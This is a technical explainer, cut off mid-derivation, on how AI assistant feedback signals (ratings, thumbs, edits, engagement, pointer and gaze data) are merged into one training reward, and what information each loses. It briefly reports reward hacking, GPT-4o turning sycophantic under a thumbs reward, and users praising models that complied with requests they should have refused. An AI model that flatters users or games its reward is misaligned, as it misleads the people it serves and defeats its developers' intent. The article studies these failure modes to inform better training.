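# Combining ratings, thumbs, edits and engagement into one reward: when information is lost

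## Feedback signals and how they become a reward

Companies that build AI chat assistants train them partly on the reactions of users and testers. Some people rate an answer out of five, tap a thumbs-up, or rewrite part of a draft before sending it, but most just type their next message or close the window. Each recorded reaction is a feedback signal. Standard training methods need a single number for each answer, called the scalar reward, so developers combine the signals into one number, usually a weighted sum with fixed weights. What information this loses, and whether the loss matters, depends partly on how the signals relate to one another and partly on how strongly training optimizes the reward.

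A chat assistant begins as a language model, a program that has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers fine-tune it on good example answers and then apply reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in this step the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score from the reward signals, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. It adds that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. OpenAI published this explanation shortly after withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward from users' thumbs, among other changes, and made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic.

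### The signals

A rating is a score for one answer on its own. In an example from *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training from human feedback, an annotator gives the sentence "Paris is the capital of France, known for the Eiffel Tower" 4 out of 5.

In a comparison, an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert's example in *Lecture 2* is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names the scattering of short wavelengths, the other says vaguely that it is basically just physics, and the annotator picks the first. Some interfaces also have annotators rate how much better the winner is. Anthropic's early Claude models, for example, were trained with data from an eight-point scale that had no option for a tie. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to a winner and a loser and keeps ratings on the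 side, so some information about the strength of preferences is lost before any signals are combined.

A thumb is a single bit, up or down, on one answer. For example, a user who asks for a recipe without nuts and gets one with almonds taps thumbs-down. Emoji reactions work the same way. Thumbs are usually optional, which affects what they mean. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a taxonomy of feedback types, a reaction that someone volunteers probably marks a very good or very bad answer, while a reaction to a direct question need not. Silence is harder to interpret because it can mean agreement or nothing at all.

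An edit is a change that the user makes to the assistant's text. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) consider an assistant that drafts an email from a short description and a user who fixes the draft before using it. They measure the change by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text, which is zero if the user leaves the draft alone. An edit can be used in three ways: the final text as an example to imitate, the pair of texts as a comparison in which the edited version is preferred, and the distance as a penalty to minimize.

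An engagement measure is behaviour that the company logs without asking for a judgement, such as session length, follow-up turns or return visits. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) record whether the user sends another message within ten minutes of a response. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who make the coding assistant Cursor, track how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up and how often the assistant's code remains in the user's project.

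### Fitting a reward model

During reinforcement learning, the assistant produces huge numbers of new answers that no person will read. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict a feedback signal from the prompt and the answer, and they use its prediction as the reward. The reward model is typically another language model with a small output layer that returns one number instead of text.

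For comparisons the usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A neural network more naturally produces scores that can be negative, so developers write $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and call $r_i$ the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

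$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

If two options have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to prefer either one. If one option scores 1 point higher, the judge prefers it about 73 percent of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95 percent of the time.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes fitting the scores with the loss $-\log \sigma(r(y_c) - r(y_r))$, computed for each pair of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, and a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

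A thumb has no partner to compare with, so developers fit a classifier instead. The classifier outputs a probability $p$ that the answer will get the reaction, and with $s = 1$ if the reaction came and $s = 0$ if it did not, the loss is

$$-\left[\,s \log p + (1 - s)\log(1 - p)\,\right].$$

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a classifier for the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's assistant. Only about 0.1 percent of messages receive a Love, so they assembled a million examples in which 10 percent did. They labelled every message without a Love as zero, so a user who hated the answer looks the same in the data as one who never reacts to anything. Nie and colleagues used the same kind of classifier for thumbs, written feedback and the ten-minute continuation. Misra and colleagues fit a model directly to the edit distance by minimising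 the squared error.

These predictions come in different units. A Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero and no upper limit, a classifier's output lies between 0 and 1, and an edit distance counts changes to characters or words.

### Training the assistant on the reward

The assistant in training is called the policy, written $\pi$: for each prompt $x$ it assigns probabilities to possible answers $y$. The usual aim, in Lambert's notation, is to maximise

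$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x, y)\,\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, generally the assistant as it was before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. When $\beta$ is small, the policy can move far from where it started to increase its reward.

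Rejection sampling is a simpler procedure in which the developer generates several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model on it. Nie and colleagues ended up using their thumbs-up and continuation classifiers only to select data this way. For reinforcement learning they used a model of annotators' comparisons, and they call the effective use of user signals in that stage an open research question. Both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning train the policy using a single number, which doesn't show which signals made it high.

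### The weighted sum

With $k$ signals $s_1, \dots, s_k$, or reward models' predictions of them, the commonest merger is

$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_k s_k.$$

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) gives this sum as one standard way to combine several rewards into a single objective. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies with several rewards reduce them to one number with this or a related formula. Developers have to tune the weights by hand, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, and the components may pull the policy in conflicting directions.

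A made-up example shows the effect of adding the signals together. A user asks whether a shop must refund a faulty kettle and wants a letter to send. Answer A states the rule and supplies a short letter; the user changes a few words and leaves. Answer B sympathises at length, supplies a looser letter and ends with a question that keeps the user talking. All four signals run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

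| Signal | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Share of the draft kept | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the user continues | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A's lead on the rating and the draft is worth 0.20, as is B's lead on the thumb and the continuation, so training on $r$ rewards the two answers equally. That is fine if the developer is indifferent between them, but otherwise it loses a difference that matters to the developer. It is also impossible to recover the profile from the total of 0.70, which gives one equation in four unknowns.

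The tie also depends on the exact weights. Shifting 0.1 of weight from the rating to the continuation makes B win by 0.73 to 0.63, while shifting 0.1 the other way makes A win by 0.77 to 0.67. The choice of units can distort the result too. If the developer logged minutes of further conversation, say 2 for A and 30 for B, the same weight of 0.2 would add 0.4 to A's total and 6 to B's, and the other signals would hardly affect the comparison.

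Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for Love. They gave each reward its own set of prompts and used the weights to set how much each task counted in training, rather than adding up the three rewards for each answer.

### Some statistical vocabulary

Whether a sum like this makes sense depends partly on how the signals vary together. We can put them in a table with one row per answer and one column per signal.

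Correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. It ranges from −1, where one falls in strict proportion as the other rises, through 0, where they have no straight-line relation, to 1, where they rise and fall in strict proportion. Han and colleagues found that Love generally correlated positively with helpfulness and negatively with safety.

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that analysts infer from things they do observe. Examples include how much a person values an answer and an item's strength in the Bradley–Terry model.

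A factor is a latent variable that an analyst assumes causes the correlations among several signals. If ratings, thumbs-up and follow-up messages all rise together, people may value the answers more. The cause may also be a confounder, which is something other than preference that moves several signals at once, such as some users' habit of reacting to everything.

A loading measures how strongly one signal is linked to a factor. Its square is the share of the signal's variance (its spread around the average) that the factor accounts for. If the thumbs signal has a loading of 0.8, the factor accounts for 64 percent of its variance, and the other 36 percent comes from elsewhere.

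A component is a weighted combination of the columns that is uncorrelated with the other components, and its eigenvalue is the amount of variance it carries. With $k$ signals on a common scale, the eigenvalues add up to $k$. Four signals that all correlate with one another at 0.5 have eigenvalues of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, whereas four unrelated signals have four eigenvalues of 1.

### Signals, people and attributes

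People arguing about scalar rewards often treat three different reductions as one. One of the three is merging signals, which combines several reactions to an answer, perhaps all from the same user, into a single number.

Combining feedback from different people is a separate problem from combining different kinds of feedback. Developers commonly fit a reward model to the pooled comparisons of many crowdworkers. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) connects this practice to the question of whose values the model encodes. Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, that no voting rule can combine individual rankings and satisfy a few basic conditions of fairness, is also about combining the preferences of different people.

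Quality attributes can also be merged into one reward. The HelpSteer dataset, on which *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) trains a reward model, has separate criteria for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) observes that in many deployments the reward is a weighted combination of such criteria.

Merging signals is easy to confuse with merging attributes or merging people, because the algebra can be the same weighted sum each time. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* puts correctness, format, fluency, safety and user preference into one such sum, which mixes attributes of an answer with a person's reaction to it. Thumbs-up data can also combine attributes and people before session length is added, since each user has already traded accuracy against tone and the company then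 averages the taps of a million users. But even one user who cares about a single attribute, such as whether a piece of code runs, can leave a thumbs-up, heavy edits and a long session on the same answer. The subject here is merging signals, and people and attributes are discussed where they affect it.

Three questions about the merged number need separate answers.

- Do the signals share one cause? Correlations bear on this, though a shared cause could turn out to be a confounder.
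- Can one number rank outcomes correctly? It sometimes can without any common cause: a shopper may trade a laptop's price against its weight at a fixed rate, although neither causes the other and nothing need lie behind both.
- Does the number stay a good guide once developers optimise a model against it? Training moves the policy towards answers unlike those that people originally judged, and some of these may raise the reward by means that do not serve what its designers wanted to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

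## What ratings, thumbs, edits and engagement each measure

Before a person's opinion of an answer reaches a company's log, the person has to notice what is good or bad about the answer, have a reason to react, and fit the reaction to what the interface offers, such as five stars or two thumbs. Psychologists who design questionnaires call this the response process. It differs between ratings, thumbs, edits and engagement, and it largely determines what a developer can learn from each.

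### Ratings and comparisons

People mostly rate and compare answers as paid work. An annotator follows written guidelines and works through a queue of prompts written by others, so the data have few gaps. A gap usually means that the annotator couldn't choose. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of comparisons, include a "neither response is valid" option for pairs where both answers have egregious faults. For all other pairs, annotators are supposed to give a preference and a short written reason. The Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner and a loser, so it can't use ties or pairs marked as having no valid response.

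Annotators often judge conversations they took no part in, and this affects the result. *Online vs Offline* (2024) compares outside raters' judgements of chatbots designed to be empathetic with those of the people who chatted with them. The two groups' judgements did not match, and the outside raters agreed little with one another.

Annotators also use scales differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this with 150 Chinese paintings and 15 experts, five for each category of painting. The experts scored every painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs. The researchers then ranked the paintings by each expert's judgements. Agreement between experts' rankings was 0.70 for scores and 0.80 for comparisons, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. As a rough check on quality,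 the researchers also compared the rankings with groups of high, medium and low quality that the experts had agreed on through discussion. For sets of one painting from each group, the order was right 92 percent of the time in rankings from comparisons and 86 percent in rankings from scores.

But comparisons don't record how good either answer is. An annotator who prefers one of two terrible answers leaves the same record as one who prefers one of two excellent answers. To fix the scale, Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as anchors. Two methods of converting comparisons into scores gave results that differed by an average of 0.16 points with these anchors and 0.28 without them.

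For chat answers, the best-known evidence comes from Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected human scores from 1 to 7 for answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and separately collected comparisons of the same answers. To check the scores against the comparisons, they counted the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner. The results for 500 pairs are below, as percentages of all pairs.

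| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: A wins | Comparison: B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: A higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: B higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The diagonal adds up to 40.6 percent, so ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 59 percent of the pairs. Most of these disagreements were a tie in one format and a winner in the other, which happened in 45 percent of all pairs. The two formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2 percent.

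People also disagree a lot when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, with half credit if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Under the same half-credit rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1 percent of the time. So most of the disagreement between the formats could be the ordinary disagreement between any two sets of human judgements.

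There is also some evidence of a real difference between ratings and comparisons. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who scored them marked the dense answer down for ignoring part of the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people evaluated the picks by comparison, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people evaluated the picks with scores, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the ratings-trained one. These differences are modest for 553 test prompts, but they fit older survey research,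 reviewed in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which found that rankings and ratings model overall preference about equally well while capturing different aspects of it.

Qualified annotators can also be inconsistent within one format. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), human evaluators of complex answers had trouble keeping their preferences stable and transitive. An intransitive judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no scores for the three answers can reproduce those preferences.

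All of this concerns agreement between people, and people can agree on something false. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) reports an experiment that varied whether answers were factually correct. This had no statistically significant effect on how correct users thought the answers were. Yet users' ratings of qualities such as correctness correlated highly with their overall satisfaction. Users who like an answer may assume it is right, in which case a correctness rating adds little to a satisfaction rating.

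### Thumbs

Users have to interrupt what they are doing to tap a thumb, and they rarely do. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied the logs of a coding assistant that Google's developers use internally. They sampled 372 people who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. Roughly 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent, had a thumb.

Developers can learn almost nothing from a missing thumb, and the thumbs they do receive are a skewed sample. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 answers satisfy the user, and that satisfied users tap thumbs-up 0.5 percent of the time while dissatisfied users tap thumbs-down 5 percent of the time. The log will then show 45 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, which is 47 percent approval, even though 90 percent of the answers satisfied the user.

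*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns about this problem in its own thumbs data. It therefore treats trends over time as informative but does not compare the absolute rates with those of general traffic. Even the trends are reliable only if users' tapping habits stay the same, and a redesigned button could change those habits suddenly.

A thumb also has only two values. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund et al., 2025) gives the example of a policy on abortion and a policy on traffic, each with 60 percent approval. On a finer scale, opinions on abortion might cluster at the two extremes and opinions on traffic near the middle, but the yes-or-no results are identical.

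To test how much the number of points on a rating scale matters, one study had 39 crowdworkers answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then reduced the answers to five points and to two. The task was to predict a wider group's answers from those of a few people. To do as well as simple averaging, a trained predictor needed 54 percent fewer people on the 11-point scale and 44 percent fewer on the five-point scale. On the two-point scale it had almost no advantage, because the answers had hardly any detail left for a better method to use.

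Users generally tap a thumb right after reading, before they have run the code or cooked the recipe, so the thumb mostly reflects how the answer comes across. Tone and flattery can earn a thumbs-up as easily as accuracy can, which is one reason OpenAI's thumbs reward came under suspicion when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

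Nam and colleagues compared thumbs with the sentiment of the user's next message. Only 32 turns had both a thumb and a clearly positive or negative next message. The two were associated, with a test statistic that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. But both reactions came from the same user, so the association doesn't show whether the code was good.

### Edits

People edit a draft because they want to use it, and they often know things the assistant did not, such as the right date for a meeting. This makes their edits unusually informative, but only for text they intend to send, publish or run. A user who gives up on a draft and writes their own from scratch may leave no edit.

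When a user leaves a draft unchanged, which Misra and colleagues call an empty edit, the draft may have been perfect, or the user may have been in a hurry or missed a mistake. Edit distance measures the user's effort in fixing a draft, so it doesn't count errors the user overlooks. It can therefore agree with an independent judgement of quality only to the extent that users catch the errors.

Edit distance also discards what the user changed. Take a draft that reads "Your appointment is on Tuesday at ten. Bring your passport." One user corrects Tuesday to Thursday. Counted in words, the edit distance is 1. Another user finds the draft curt and sends this instead:

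"Hi Sam, just a quick reminder that your appointment is on Tuesday at ten. Please remember to bring your passport. See you then!"

The user kept all ten original words in order and added 13, so the distance is 13. If a developer uses the distance as a penalty, the penalty for a curt tone is 13 times the penalty for giving the wrong day for an appointment. A third user who changes "ten" to "10" produces a distance of 1, the same as the factual correction. No fixed weight on the edit signal can separate these two edits, because it scales both penalties equally.

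The edited text still contains this information, and some methods are designed to use it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduces PRELUDE, a framework in which an assistant works for the same user over many rounds. The framework assumes that a latent preference, which may depend on the context, drives all the edits in a round. The assistant tries to infer that preference and apply it when writing. According to the paper, users may still make edits even if the assistant infers the preference correctly, because it may apply the preference clumsily and users sometimes edit against their own preferences.

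In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) test how much the content of a correction helps a model, though with simulated feedback rather than edits. They had a language model plant errors in answers to 500 hard prompts, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. They then asked a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) to improve the damaged answers, with varying amounts of feedback. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model repaired the planted error. The two middle rows come from a subset of 400 damaged answers.

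| Feedback given to the model | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Telling the small model only that something was wrong, which is about what a thumbs-down conveys, raised the share of answers it repaired by 10 percentage points, while a full correction raised it by 32. Elsewhere the paper reports that the small model repaired 43 percent without feedback and 78 percent with a full correction, a similar gap. Another language model judged whether each error was gone, and its judgments matched those of human annotators well on these planted errors. The models were revising existing answers and were not being trained, so the numbers only roughly indicate how much information a reward would lose.

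The acceptance rate, the share of a programming tool's suggestions that the developer accepts, is related to edits but is a cruder measure. Nam and colleagues consider it useful for autocompletion but not for chat, where users don't have to accept anything. An accepted suggestion also isn't necessarily good, because the developer may use it as a starting point and rewrite most of it. The makers of Cursor partly address this by tracking how much of the code stays in the project.

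### Session length and return visits

Every user generates engagement data just by using the product, so it doesn't depend on who is willing to give feedback. But it is hard to tell from the data why someone stayed or left.

In Google's logs, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, positive ones about 6 and neutral ones about 4. In long conversations, the assistant often kept failing while the developer kept asking, so rewarding length in this product would probably reward failure. Longer conversations also have more chances to contain an emotional message, which makes them less likely to count as neutral. This may explain part of the pattern, but not why negative conversations ran longer than positive ones.

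We can't generalize from this to every product, because these were professionals who wanted working code. Someone who talks to a social chatbot for company may well stay because they enjoy it, and Meta assumes this when it uses the ten-minute continuation as a signal.

Short sessions are just as ambiguous. About a third of the conversations in Google's logs had a single user turn. Some of these developers presumably got what they needed and others gave up, but the session length is one turn in both cases.

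Return visits give some information about the product as a whole, but they arrive late and can't be traced to a particular answer. Nam and colleagues calculated each developer's average sentiment over four weeks and checked whether that person used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2 percent of the variance in who came back. People also stop using a coding assistant because they change projects or go on holiday.

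All these figures use sentiment as a proxy for satisfaction, and a language model estimated the sentiment. Two of the researchers labelled 150 turns by hand, and the automatic label matched theirs 75 percent of the time. The study did not separately measure whether the assistant's answers were correct, so we can't use it to judge how well session length or return visits track quality.

### Feedback written into conversations

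Users often react to an answer in their next message, for example by writing "that's wrong, it should be sorted by date" or by asking the same thing again in different words. They do this to get a better answer, but the developer can also use these messages as feedback. They are far more common than thumbs and give more detail about the problem, but somebody has to find and interpret them.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people try out and compare models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. They labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. From the fifth turn on, 109 of 111 turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in only about 8 percent of turns.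 Much of the gap arises because Liu and colleagues count any rephrased request or request for missing information as negative feedback. Most of their conversations also came from an earlier dataset built around examples of feedback.

Finding this feedback automatically is hard. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36 percent of the turns that contained feedback, and it was right 55 percent of the time when choosing between positive, negative and none. A reward based on these labels would contain the same errors.

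Praise was rare. In both collections, the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than random prompts, and when Liu and colleagues read through examples, they found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused. In WildChat, praise tended to follow the highest-quality prompts, often specific and challenging requests that the model had handled well. In LMSYS, it tended to follow the lowest-quality prompts, many of them attempts to get around the model's safety training, so praise there can indicate a safety failure rather than good work.

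Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints help produce better answers. For answers that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote one new version using the complaint and another using only the original request. A reward model given the complaint scored the informed version higher 48 percent of the time, and one given only the original request did so 19 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on the informed versions gave mixed results. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions after training on the informed versions, and 6.38 after training on the others. On a benchmark of harder questions, the scores were 23.4 and 28.0, respectively.

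Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges were at fault, not the feedback. Besides the planted errors, they used 1,000 real complaints. They first removed complaints that reflected personal taste, such as one from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions that it should be vegan, which left about half. The large model addressed the problem in 89 percent of cases when given the complaint and 70 percent without it. The small model's rates were 53 and 26 percent.

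They then took the cases where only the informed version had addressed the problem and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. It chose the informed version 34 percent of the time for the large model's answers and 54 percent for the small model's. For planted errors, the figures rose to 55 and 81 percent. Gemini tended to miss the errors that the large model had also failed to fix without help, and the paper finds that Gemini gave too much credit to changes of style.

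The planted errors are good evidence that feedback can contain information a strong model lacks, but its value in ordinary conversations is less certain. For real complaints, the test was whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read it. The automatic checker also agreed only weakly with human annotators on these cases, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the planted errors, where the right answer was known, kappa was 0.81. Human judges could not settle the matter because the answers were too long and technical to compare reliably without great difficulty.

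### Mouse movements and gaze

Some researchers have looked for signals that require even less from the user. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recruited crowdworkers to question AI models about topics the workers had heard of but didn't know well, and kept the data of 59 workers after quality checks. In some tasks the workers scored one answer at a time, and in others they chose between two shown side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse pointer and estimated from the webcam where the worker was looking.

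The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, to predict which of two answers the worker preferred. It used features such as how far the worker had read and how long they had spent on each answer. On 695 comparisons, it was right 64 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for reward models given only the text and 50 percent for guessing. The 64 percent is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the parts they later tested on. Without that selection step, accuracy was 61 percent.

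Pointer data was more useful than gaze data, mainly because people have to scroll through long answers and the pointer then follows their reading. Gaze mattered more for short answers. Both signals depend on the page as well as the answer. For instance, workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. A real product would also have no pointer data from people on phones.

The signals explained only about 5 percent of the variance in scores of single answers. Chang and colleagues suggest that workers differ in how generously they score, and noticed that workers rarely changed their score within a session. When the researchers instead asked workers whether the current answer was better than the previous one, 70 percent of the judgements favoured the current one, so the order of the answers probably also affected the judgements.

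All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the same worker's stated preferences. To check quality separately, Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had GPT-4.1-mini score the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. Training on predictions from the pointer alone raised the average score by 0.35 points. Predictions from pointer and gaze raised it by 0.19, predictions from the text by 0.12, and the workers' own stated preferences by 0.11, each with a standard error of about 0.05.

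It's odd that stated preferences did worse than a rough prediction of them. The researchers attributed this to the training method, which could give more weight to confident predictions but had no confidence values for the stated preferences. Pointer and gaze data together also predicted preferences slightly better than pointer data alone but led to a smaller improvement, possibly because the gaze data were noisy. In a test with human judges, one of the models improved after training on pointer and gaze data, but the test covered only 30 prompts, and two workers' overall scores for the same answer had a correlation of only 0.25.

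## What it means for several signals to reflect one preference

A user who taps thumbs-up on a draft, sends it almost unchanged and comes back the next day may have done all three because they valued the draft. If signals usually arise this way, merging them makes sense, as averaging several thermometer readings does, because each has its own error and the errors partly cancel. Statisticians express this idea in the one-factor model.

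### The one-factor model

Let $\theta$ be how much a person values an answer. The model assumes that each signal is a multiple of $\theta$ plus an error:

$$s_i = \lambda_i\,\theta + \varepsilon_i.$$

*A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* gives the same equation for medical questionnaires, where $\theta$ could be the severity of an illness and the signals could be a patient's answers. Here $\lambda_i$ is the signal's loading, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects the signal, such as a user being in a hurry. To keep the arithmetic simple, we put $\theta$ and all the signals on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. The error variance $\psi_i$ is then $1 - \lambda_i^2$, so a signal with a loading of 0.8 has an error variance of 0.36.

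The errors must also be independent of $\theta$ and of one another, so the signals are unrelated once $\theta$ is fixed. Among answers that users valued equally, those with high ratings would be no more likely to have a thumbs-up than those with low ratings. Real feedback may well violate this. A rating and a thumb given in the same minute both depend on the user's mood, and editing a draft lengthens the session whatever the user thinks of the draft.

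$\theta$ describes one person's view of one answer, so pooling feedback from people who disagree changes what $\theta$ means. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a score fitted to many people's comparisons depends partly on how the developer sampled the comparisons and fitted the model, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

### Composite indexes and confounders

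A composite index also combines several measurements into one number, but the measurements make up the quantity instead of being caused by it. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant, 2025) illustrates the difference with two health questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions, all meant to measure the severity of depression. If severity causes the answers, a patient who recovers should improve on all of them, and replacing one question with another good one would not change what the questionnaire measures. The EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, which together make up health-related quality of life. A new hip can improve mobility without relieving anxiety, and removing the pain question would change what the questionnaire measures.

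The same distinction applies to return visits. If they are a symptom of how much users value the answers, dropping them makes the reward somewhat less accurate. If the company wants return visits for their own sake, dropping them changes the goal, and the company has to choose their weight because no correlation can show how much a return visit should count. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, points out that a coherent index can have deliberately different, unrelated parts, and that changing the parts or their weights changes what the index means.

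Signals can also correlate because of a confounder, such as how readily users react. Suppose half of an assistant's users tap thumbs-up on 40 percent of answers and send a follow-up after 80 percent, while the other half tap thumbs-up on 2 percent and follow up after 20 percent. Neither group's reactions depend on quality. Across all answers, thumbs-ups and follow-ups still have a correlation of about 0.28, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence that both reflect how much users value the answers.

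The one-factor equation fits this example too, with the habit of reacting in place of $\theta$. We therefore can't identify the factor from a good fit, or from tests that count factors, such as parallel analysis. Kruasom lists other sources of misleading correlation, including a shared measurement method and direct effects of one indicator on another.

One remedy is to compare signals only within groups of similar cases. In the example, thumbs and follow-ups are unrelated within each half of the users. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies this approach to response times, which may indicate how strongly someone prefers one option but also vary for many other reasons. The groups can be based on information such as who the annotator was.

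Another remedy is to run an experiment and see which signals change. Suppose a developer gives a better model to a random half of users, and this raises $\theta$ by 0.5 on average. If the improvement affects the signals only through $\theta$, a signal with a loading of 0.8 should rise by 0.40 and one with a loading of 0.4 by 0.20. If thumbs rise and nothing else does, the factor can't fully explain the effect. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) develops formal tests of this kind. The version that uses estimated loadings needs at least three signals.

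### A condition on four signals

The model puts a restriction on the correlations themselves. Since the errors are independent, the only thing that two signals share is $\theta$, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j.$$

With four signals, we can divide them into two pairs in three ways and multiply the correlations of the two pairs. Each time, the product contains all four loadings exactly once, so the three products must be equal:

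$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23} = \lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4.$$

If four signals are correlated only because they reflect one preference, then splitting them into two pairs and multiplying the two within-pair correlations gives the same product for all three possible splits. Statisticians call this the tetrad constraint. For instance, with loadings of 0.8 for ratings, 0.8 for thumbs, 0.4 for the share of a draft kept and 0.5 for continuation, the products are 0.64 × 0.20, 0.32 × 0.40 and 0.40 × 0.32, all equal to 0.128.

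Suppose ratings and thumbs reflect how pleasant an answer is, while the share kept and continuation reflect how useful it is. Let all four loadings be 0.8, and let pleasantness and usefulness have a correlation of 0.5. The correlations are then 0.64 within each pair and 0.32 across pairs. The first product is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41, and the other two are 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10. The condition clearly fails, even though all the signals correlate positively.

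With only three signals, there is almost nothing to test. We have three correlations and three unknown loadings, so we can usually find loadings that reproduce the correlations exactly. If the correlations are $r_{12} = 0.64$ and $r_{13} = r_{23} = 0.32$, then

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}} = 0.64,$$

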